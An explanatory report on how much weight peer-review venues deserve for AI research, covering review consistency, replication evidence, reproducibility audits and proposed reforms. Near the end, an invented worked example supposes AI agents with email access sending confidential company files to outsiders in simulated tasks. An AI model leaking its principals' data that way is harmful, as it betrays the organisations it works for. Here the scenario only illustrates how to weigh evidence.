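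The founders expect that most government employees, including staff at the UK AI Security Institute and the American national laboratories, won't be able to accept payment for reviews, and neither will foreign graduate students on education visas. These reviewers could direct the fee to a charity, which the founders admit is a much weaker incentive. The Institute's staff test advanced models and are among the people best placed to review research on them, so the scheme would be less effective at recruiting some of the experts it needs most.

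The hardest objection to answer is that a small field would be judging itself. Some branches of alignment theory have so few specialists that most people able to check the proofs already think the approach is worthwhile. These reviewers may be good at finding mistaken steps but less likely to question assumptions they share. The journal's test of value is whether at least some alignment researchers should read a paper. This does little to correct the problem, because the interest of a small group of enthusiasts could be enough to pass it.

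The founders' main defence is to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields such as game theory, statistics and philosophy. Members of the advisory board may also act as ombudsmen, hearing complaints about editors. That would help authors who feel mistreated, but nobody is likely to complain about a flawed paper that everyone involved liked. Outside reviewers are more useful for catching such papers, if editors give weight to an outsider who rejects a premise the specialists take for granted.

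The journal's small size limits how much it can learn from its own experiments. The founders acknowledge that they won't have enough users for statistical power. They could still randomly assign different fees and plant errors in a few manuscripts with the authors' consent, but it might take years to collect enough reviews to detect a modest effect.

### The Unjournal

The Unjournal pays for reviews but doesn't accept or reject papers. According to its *Research candidates for evaluation*, it commissions and publishes independent evaluations of research that could inform important decisions, mainly in economics, quantitative social science and forecasting. The research is already public, often as a working paper, and the evaluations appear beside it, so criticism can reach readers who would never hear about a journal's rejection. David Reinstein, who leads The Unjournal, also co-wrote the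 October announcement of the Alignment journal.

The Alignment journal and The Unjournal cover different research. The Unjournal has evaluated a survey of experts on good safety practices at AI companies and a forecasting tournament on existential risks, neither of which fits the Alignment journal's scope. But in *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), which opened a discussion in April, The Unjournal acknowledged that it had spent more than a year following the area without settling on a clear strategy.

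The Unjournal's *Response Synthesis* (2026) collects nine replies. Most respondents who addressed technical safety did not want to expand into it, and one doubted there was a useful niche alongside the Alignment journal and the conferences. Support was strongest for work on AI's economic effects. One respondent, David Manheim, proposed reviewing company model cards and think-tank reports, which ordinary referees seldom see. This would address a gap in the evidence governments use, but assessing a model card often requires the technical expertise the others were reluctant to take on.

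The discussion also shows how difficult it is to evaluate AI research in time. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued, partly from company charts with hidden axis values, that reinforcement learning was a very inefficient way to keep improving models. Six months later The Unjournal was still deciding whether to evaluate the argument and had found no independent audit of Ord's calculations. By then, newer studies had changed the evidence. Ord told The Unjournal that his analyses had been very quick and that he would welcome more formal ones. The claim he described was also more modest than the one many readers had taken from his post.

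Several respondents suggested publishing as soon as one evaluator had reported. That would save time, but judging by the *BMJ* trials, one reviewer would catch fewer than half as many major errors as three. Adding other evaluations later would catch some of the missed errors, but early readers might not come back to see them.

Lorenzo Pacchiardi, another respondent, suggested booking evaluators' time before choosing a paper and asking them to spend an hour on one claim that its conclusion depends on. This would suit research that crosses disciplines. For the dosing paper, for example, an expert could check only whether the 500 test questions resemble what patients ask.

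## How much weight a venue should carry, and which reforms would raise it

A reader who can't commission an expert often has only the venue's name to judge a paper by. The weight that name deserves depends on who reviewed the work, what they checked, and how often such reviewers agree.

### The venues side by side

| Venue | Who judges | Measured agreement | Turnaround | What they check | Known failures |
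|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning conferences | Three or four reviewers and an area chair | Kappa of 0.34 between NeurIPS committees; correlation of 0.19 between first readings at ICLR 2027 | Four months (NeurIPS 2021) | Argument, novelty and reported results; seldom code | Invented references in about 1% of NeurIPS 2025 papers |
| FAccT and AIES | Reviewers from several fields | None known | 13 weeks (FAccT 2026); 8 weeks (AIES 2026) | The same, plus social and legal reasoning | Thin reviews; no rule that each field has a reviewer |
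| Refereed journals | An editor and usually two or more referees | Mean correlation of .34 and mean kappa of .17, mostly outside AI | 134 days to acceptance (Elsevier, 2022) | Argument and method, sometimes over several rounds | *BMJ* reviewers found about 30% of planted major errors |
| Student-edited law reviews | Law students | None known | Days or weeks to an offer, often a year to print | Every footnote, after acceptance | Fame sways editors; technical premises go untested |
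| Fast open-access journals | An academic or guest editor and at least two reviewers | None known | 37 days to acceptance (MDPI, 2022) | Argument and method, against short deadlines | About 11,300 retractions at Hindawi |
| Preprints and working papers | Nobody referees them; moderators screen some | No reviewers to compare | Days | Form and topic | The 80% ransomware figure stood for nearly seven months |
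| Online forums | Readers, after posting | None known | None | Whatever interests readers | Most posts get little expert scrutiny |
| Company websites | The company | None known | The company decides | Whatever the company chooses | Companies can leave out unwelcome findings |

As far as is known, only machine learning conferences and refereed journals have published figures for reviewer agreement. NeurIPS and ICLR have these figures because their organisers ran the experiments or released the ratings. The figures are not a reason to give the two conferences less weight, since law reviews or MDPI might do no better if somebody measured them. No venue in the table has a figure for how much more often its accepted papers are right than its rejected ones, which is what readers most want to know.

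A journal's slower process does not obviously produce papers with fewer mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues' AI checker flagged an average of 4.49 mistakes per ICLR paper, 4.68 per NeurIPS paper and 5.28 per paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, the only journal they covered. Journal papers may be longer, which would give the checker more to find. Length does not explain every difference in mistake counts, though, because the checker flagged more mistakes in recent NeurIPS papers than in older ones even when it read only the first ten pages.

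### What an acceptance is worth

Acceptance is evidence of quality only if a venue accepts good papers more often than weak ones. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability that the venue accepts a good paper divided by the probability that it accepts a weak one. Readers can apply it with Bayes' rule, which for odds is

odds after acceptance = odds before acceptance × likelihood ratio.

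In the ICLR model built by Arbuzov and colleagues, the top 32% of papers by quality belong on the accepted list, which has room for exactly that many. Before a decision, the odds that a paper belongs are therefore 0.32 ÷ 0.68, or 0.47. At the 2027 settings 58.5% of accepted papers belong, which gives odds of 0.585 ÷ 0.415, or 1.41. The likelihood ratio is therefore

1.41 ÷ 0.47 = 3.0.

At the 2023 settings, 67.5% of accepted papers belong, which gives odds of 2.08 and a ratio of 4.4. Accepting 28% of papers instead of 32% changes the two ratios only slightly, to 3.2 and 4.8.

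Acceptance at ICLR 2027 would triple the odds that a paper belongs. If a reader thinks, from the abstract, that a paper has one chance in three of belonging, acceptance would raise the probability to 60%. For a paper that starts with one chance in ten, it would raise the probability only to 25%. A rejection is weaker evidence than an acceptance. At the 2027 settings, the conference rejects 41.5% of the papers that belong and 80.5% of those that don't, so a rejection roughly halves the odds.

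These decisions are simulated, but the 2021 NeurIPS experiment gives a similar figure for real ones. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that one committee accepted 49.4% of the papers the other accepted and 14.9% of those the other rejected, so a committee was about 3.3 times as likely to accept a paper if the other had accepted it. On 24 of the 882 papers, the two committees reached opposite verdicts even though the reviewers within each committee agreed.

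None of these ratios concerns truth, because "quality" in the ICLR model is only the judgement that a paper's reviewers share. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the main claim is true in 80% of the papers that belong and in 65% of those that don't, and that reviewers have no other way to tell true claims from false ones. Then 69.8% of all submissions make a true main claim. Among papers accepted at ICLR 2027 the share is

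0.585 × 0.80 + 0.415 × 0.65 = 0.738.

The odds of truth rise from 2.31 to 2.81, a factor of only 1.2. The factor would be 1 if reviewers' taste were unrelated to truth, and less than 1 if false claims impressed them more than true ones. Nobody knows what shares of true and false claims actually impress reviewers. For a selective conference, a reader could reasonably use a factor between 1 and 2.

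### Does prestige predict sound work?

Many readers expect a famous journal to do better than this. Evidence from the life and behavioural sciences gives them little support.

In *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, Brembs (2018) compared journals by impact factor, which tracks the prestige scientists give them. Among 2,671 papers on animal experiments, those in higher-ranked journals were less likely to report randomly assigning animals to groups. Among 81 studies linking genes to psychiatric traits, those in higher-ranked journals had larger overestimates and smaller samples. Across 650 neuroscience studies, journal rank was unrelated to statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect of a given size.

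Some evidence did favor higher-ranked journals: they published fewer duplicated images, and two of four medical studies found that they met more of the criteria for good evidence. Brembs also argues that the journal hierarchy threatens publicly funded science, so his reading of the studies deserves some caution. Errors get through at ordinary journals too. His article, in a Frontiers journal, first said that rejection rates at the top journals had fallen below 10%, and Brembs's *Corrigendum* (2018) corrected "rejection" to "acceptance" eight months later.

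Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, tested whether journal prestige predicts replication. They gathered 190 attempts to repeat published findings, mostly in psychology, of which 80 (42.1%) succeeded. Findings from journals with higher impact factors replicated less often, but the Bayes factor was 1.5. This means the data were only 1.5 times as likely if a relation existed as if none did, which is almost no evidence either way. When they dropped the eight papers from journals with the highest impact factors, the Bayes factor for a negative relation rose to 6.6. They had not registered their analyses in advance, and the replicated studies were not a representative sample.

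They also examined 45,144 articles for statistical reporting errors. Journals with higher impact factors had slightly fewer, but this advantage disappeared above an impact factor of 2. Prestigious journals may have a weak record because they favor surprising results. In a subset of 100 replications, surprising findings replicated less often, and they were somewhat more common in journals with higher impact factors. The prestige of the first author's university did not predict whether a finding replicated, which matters for readers who trusted the ransomware figure because of MIT's name.

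Replication rates are a starting point for judging any refereed study of people. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate findings from 164 papers in 54 well-known journals. Judged by statistical significance, 49.3% succeeded, and the median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Other definitions of success gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A failed replication does not prove the original wrong, since the second study may differ in a way that matters. But studies of how AI persuades users or changes their work use the same methods, and readers have no obvious reason to expect them to replicate better.

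Few simple signals help much in predicting whether a finding is repeatable. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* reports a median correlation of only 0.08 between measures of repeatability and other possible signs of credibility. In psychology, *Challenging the N-Heuristic* reports that original sample size did not predict replication at all, while larger effects replicated somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.21).

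None of this research covers machine learning conferences or law journals, where prestige might work differently, though no one has shown that it works better there. The record of what a particular review achieved is more useful than the journal's rank. For the emergent misalignment paper, readers can see which new experiments *Nature*'s referees prompted.

### The check that each kind of claim needs

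For an experiment on a model, the most important check is an independent rerun, preferably with other test questions and another model. Reruns are easier with the original code. *Position* (2026), a paper on making results easier to verify, reports that around 50% of papers at leading conferences have public code, while an earlier count for 2024 found 20%. Code is often not enough to reproduce a result. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites an attempt to reproduce eight language processing papers from open code and data, with a success rate of 25%.

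*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents one result to reproduce from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights. The best rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model itself and 15% when it had to write the code. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget, so many probably failed because the agent stopped early, not because the paper was at fault.

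A much larger effort covered ICML 2026. Hugging Face's guide *Reproducing ICML 2026* instructs coding agents to reproduce the major claims of every paper. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 participants used such agents to examine 2,226 accepted papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Nobody tested rejected papers in the same way, so the figures don't provide a likelihood ratio for acceptance, but readers can now sometimes find a rerun of a conference paper within months.

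Checking a proof means following every step. Proof-checking software can do this if the authors supply a formal version, and readers can then verify the result by confirming that the formal statement matches the claim in the text. Without a formal version, conference review is a poor safeguard, because authors often put proofs in appendices that reviewers need not read. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged more mistakes in mathematics and formulas than in any other category. The Alignment journal aims for close reading of proofs, but its proposed fee per page excludes appendices, so reviewers would earn nothing extra for reading the pages that may need it most. Readers also have to judge whether a theorem's assumptions hold for any real AI system, because a proof checker can't determine that.

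Referees cannot verify a forecast before its outcome is known. If a paper predicts that AI agents will carry out most cyberattacks by 2029, a referee can test its assumptions and arithmetic, but the best check is a prediction precise enough to score in 2029, made by a forecaster whose earlier predictions have been scored. None of the venues in the table routinely scores predictions. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets do, but their record is mixed. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) concludes that markets can predict replications to some extent, but that running the replication is much more informative.

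Legal arguments need a specialist in the relevant body of law to look for flaws, and refereed law journals are the most likely to provide that scrutiny before publication. Later court decisions test arguments about what the law already is in a way no journal can, but they don't test arguments about what the law should be, which usually depend on a factual premise that lawyers can't check.

Incident statistics need to be checked, and almost anyone can start without special data by asking what counts as an incident, who reported it, and which cases the total leaves out. Adding up one table was enough to expose the problem with the ransomware figure. Referees at conferences and journals may ask these questions, but they never see many of the figures, which come from company reports and surveys. Requiring companies to report serious incidents would give better totals.

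### Two procedures

A researcher deciding whether to build on a finding has weeks, and can afford to check it directly.

1. Write down the exact claim and its type. If it combines two types, treat them separately.
2. Estimate how often claims of that type hold up. For a study of people in a well-known journal, start at about half.
3. Multiply the odds by a factor between 1 and 2 for acceptance at a selective conference. Leave them alone for acceptance by any law review or for publication in a journal of unknown standards.
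4. Read the public reviews, where they exist, for the check that this type of claim needs. Pay attention to a lone low score, since often only one reviewer notices a flaw.
5. Look for reruns and rebuttals, and discount any whose authors overlap with the original team.
6. Do the cheapest missing check before building anything on the result.

A policy adviser with one day can't rerun an experiment but can get several independent opinions. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* describes groups that used structured discussion to judge whether "fast science", findings produced quickly in a crisis, would replicate. Beginners classified 69% of the claims correctly and experienced participants 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. An adviser therefore need not wait for the most eminent expert. Software is a weaker substitute. In April 2026 Brian Nosek,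 who helped lead a large project on scoring research credibility, told The New York Times (2026) that machine predictions picked up some signal but were not accurate enough to use alone. Newer models may do better.

1. Find the original source and copy out the sentence on which the advice would depend. Press reports often change it.
2. Ask what the authors counted, out of what total, and who gains if people believe the figure.
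3. Search for a correction, a rerun or a named critic.
4. Send the claim to two or three people with no tie to the authors, from different fields if the claim crosses them. Ask each for the weakest step and a probability before they see one another's answers.
5. Choose the action by how hard it would be to undo.

The venue's name barely enters this list. It helps mainly in deciding which of several papers to read first.

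### One invented finding, judged twice

Suppose a NeurIPS paper reports that AI agents with access to a company's email sent confidential files to outsiders in 48 of 400 simulated tasks, or 12%. Its abstract says that one in eight companies using such agents will have a leak within a year.

A researcher who wants to design a defence against these leaks keeps the 12%, which comes from an experiment on a model, and drops the "one in eight", a forecast for which the paper gives no method. The released code shows that the 400 tasks are 20 scenarios in 20 versions each, and that two scenarios account for 30 of the 48 leaks. Without those two, the leak rate is 18 in 360, or 5%.

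Before considering the venue, the researcher put a 60% chance on another team, using its own scenarios, seeing leaks in more than 5% of tasks. NeurIPS acceptance multiplies the odds by 1.2, which raises the chance to 64%. A rerun would change the estimate far more. If it would succeed 80% of the time when the claim is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, a success would raise the chance to about 94% and a failure would lower it to about 29%. The researcher therefore writes ten new scenarios and runs them first.

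A minister wants to know by evening whether to stop government departments from using email agents. The minister's adviser finds that the briefing repeats "one in eight companies" as a measured fact. The paper behind that figure counted tasks, and no company took part. Two of its authors work for a firm that sells monitoring software, and no one has published a replication. An engineer outside the firm tells the adviser that the simulated agents could open every file, which most departments would not allow. A records officer says that nobody knows which departments have connected agents to email.

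The adviser recommends leaving the figure out of the minister's speech, asking every department within a week which agents can read its email, and switching off the agents' access to sensitive files until the department answers. Departments can restore access in an afternoon if the paper turns out to be wrong. The adviser would have given the same advice about a preprint, because the NeurIPS reviewers had no more evidence for the forecast than the adviser did.

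### Matching reforms to weaknesses

| Reform | Weakness it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate reviews for a sample of papers | Most venues don't know how consistent they are | NeurIPS ran it in 2014 and 2021; it measures the problem without reducing it |
| More reviews per paper | Chance decides many borderline papers | In the ICLR model, 33,000 more reviews add 2.3 points to the share of accepted papers that belong |
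| A staged funnel with ranked summaries | The same, and the cost of reviewing | Simulation only |
| Rerunning authors' code before publication | Reviewers take results on trust | One audit of 36 papers led to 20 requests for repair or clarification; no comparison group |
| AI error checkers | Reviewers miss mistakes | The best system found 71 of 100 planted errors, the worst 30 |
| Software checks of references, confirmed by people | Invented references | ICLR 2026 used them and rejected papers before a decision |
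| Paying reviewers | Too few people agree to review | In a medical trial, completed reviews rose from 42% to 50%, with no gain in rated quality |
| Publishing reviews or reviewers' summaries | Readers can't see what reviewers checked | Several venues do it; no known measure of its effect on readers |
| A reviewer from each field, with discussion | Nobody checks the step between two fields | No known trial |
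| A technical reader for accepted law articles | Student editors can't test technical premises | No known trial |
| Limits on guest editors' own papers | Conflicts of interest in special issues | The share fell sharply after an index threatened to drop journals |

Some of these reforms would help a venue sort papers by reviewers' shared judgement, and the likelihood ratio measures how much. Giving ICLR 2027 as many reviews per paper as the year before would raise the ratio from 3.0 to 3.3. If its simulation is right, the funnel would pick 76% of the best quarter of papers instead of 53% when a quarter are accepted, which would raise the ratio from 3.4 to 9.5.

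Better sorting does much less to filter out false claims. Under the invented shares used earlier (80% of the better papers and 65% of the others make true claims), the funnel would raise the factor for truth from 1.2 to only about 1.5. An audit that removed a third of the false claims from the current list of accepted papers would raise it to 1.8. Nobody has measured how many false claims an audit removes, so the comparison shows only that a modest direct check could help more than a large improvement in ranking.

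*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit of 36 accepted papers at the conference STAI-X 2026. Authors filled in a checklist for each figure and table, giving the command to run, the expected result and anything outsiders could not reproduce. An AI agent ran the code where it could and drafted questions. People approved each question before authors saw it, and the conference would not publish a paper with an unresolved question.

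The agent's first attempt succeeded for 48 of 133 results. Of the 85 failures, 68 were judged in the audit to need no action from the authors. A run can fail, for example, because the data are private or the full experiment takes too long. Three of the 48 successes needed a repair or clarification. In all, the audit found 20 issues in ten papers, including missing code and differences between the code and the paper. The organisers closed all 20, although full reproduction remained unverified in some cases.

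A larger conference would have to deal with two weaknesses in the audit. Dong and colleagues repeated it with blank checklists and found that authors' answers affected which code the agent inspected and whether it asked for changes, so an author could steer the agent away from a weak result. Auditors also make mistakes. In the ICML 2026 effort, the organisers withdrew a claim that a paper was wrong after noticing that the rerun had compared runtimes in different units.

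AI error checkers are cheaper than rerunning experiments because they only read the paper. Litvak found that different systems miss different errors, so a venue would catch more by combining several. Refine, the kind of service that the Alignment journal plans to use, found the most errors that every other system missed, but at a high cost per error. Checkers are least useful when a paper leaves something out, such as which two scenarios produced most of the leaks.

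Venues differ in which reform they need first. NeurIPS and ICLR already have figures on review consistency and could use additional reviewing time to rerun code, starting with papers whose claims are likely to reach governments. FAccT could require a reviewer for each field on which a conclusion depends and compare the flaws found by those panels and by ordinary ones. Law reviews could start by adding a technical reader. Fast journals would gain most from editors who don't depend on the people they judge. Companies could let outsiders choose and rerun a few of the tests behind each new model's safety report.
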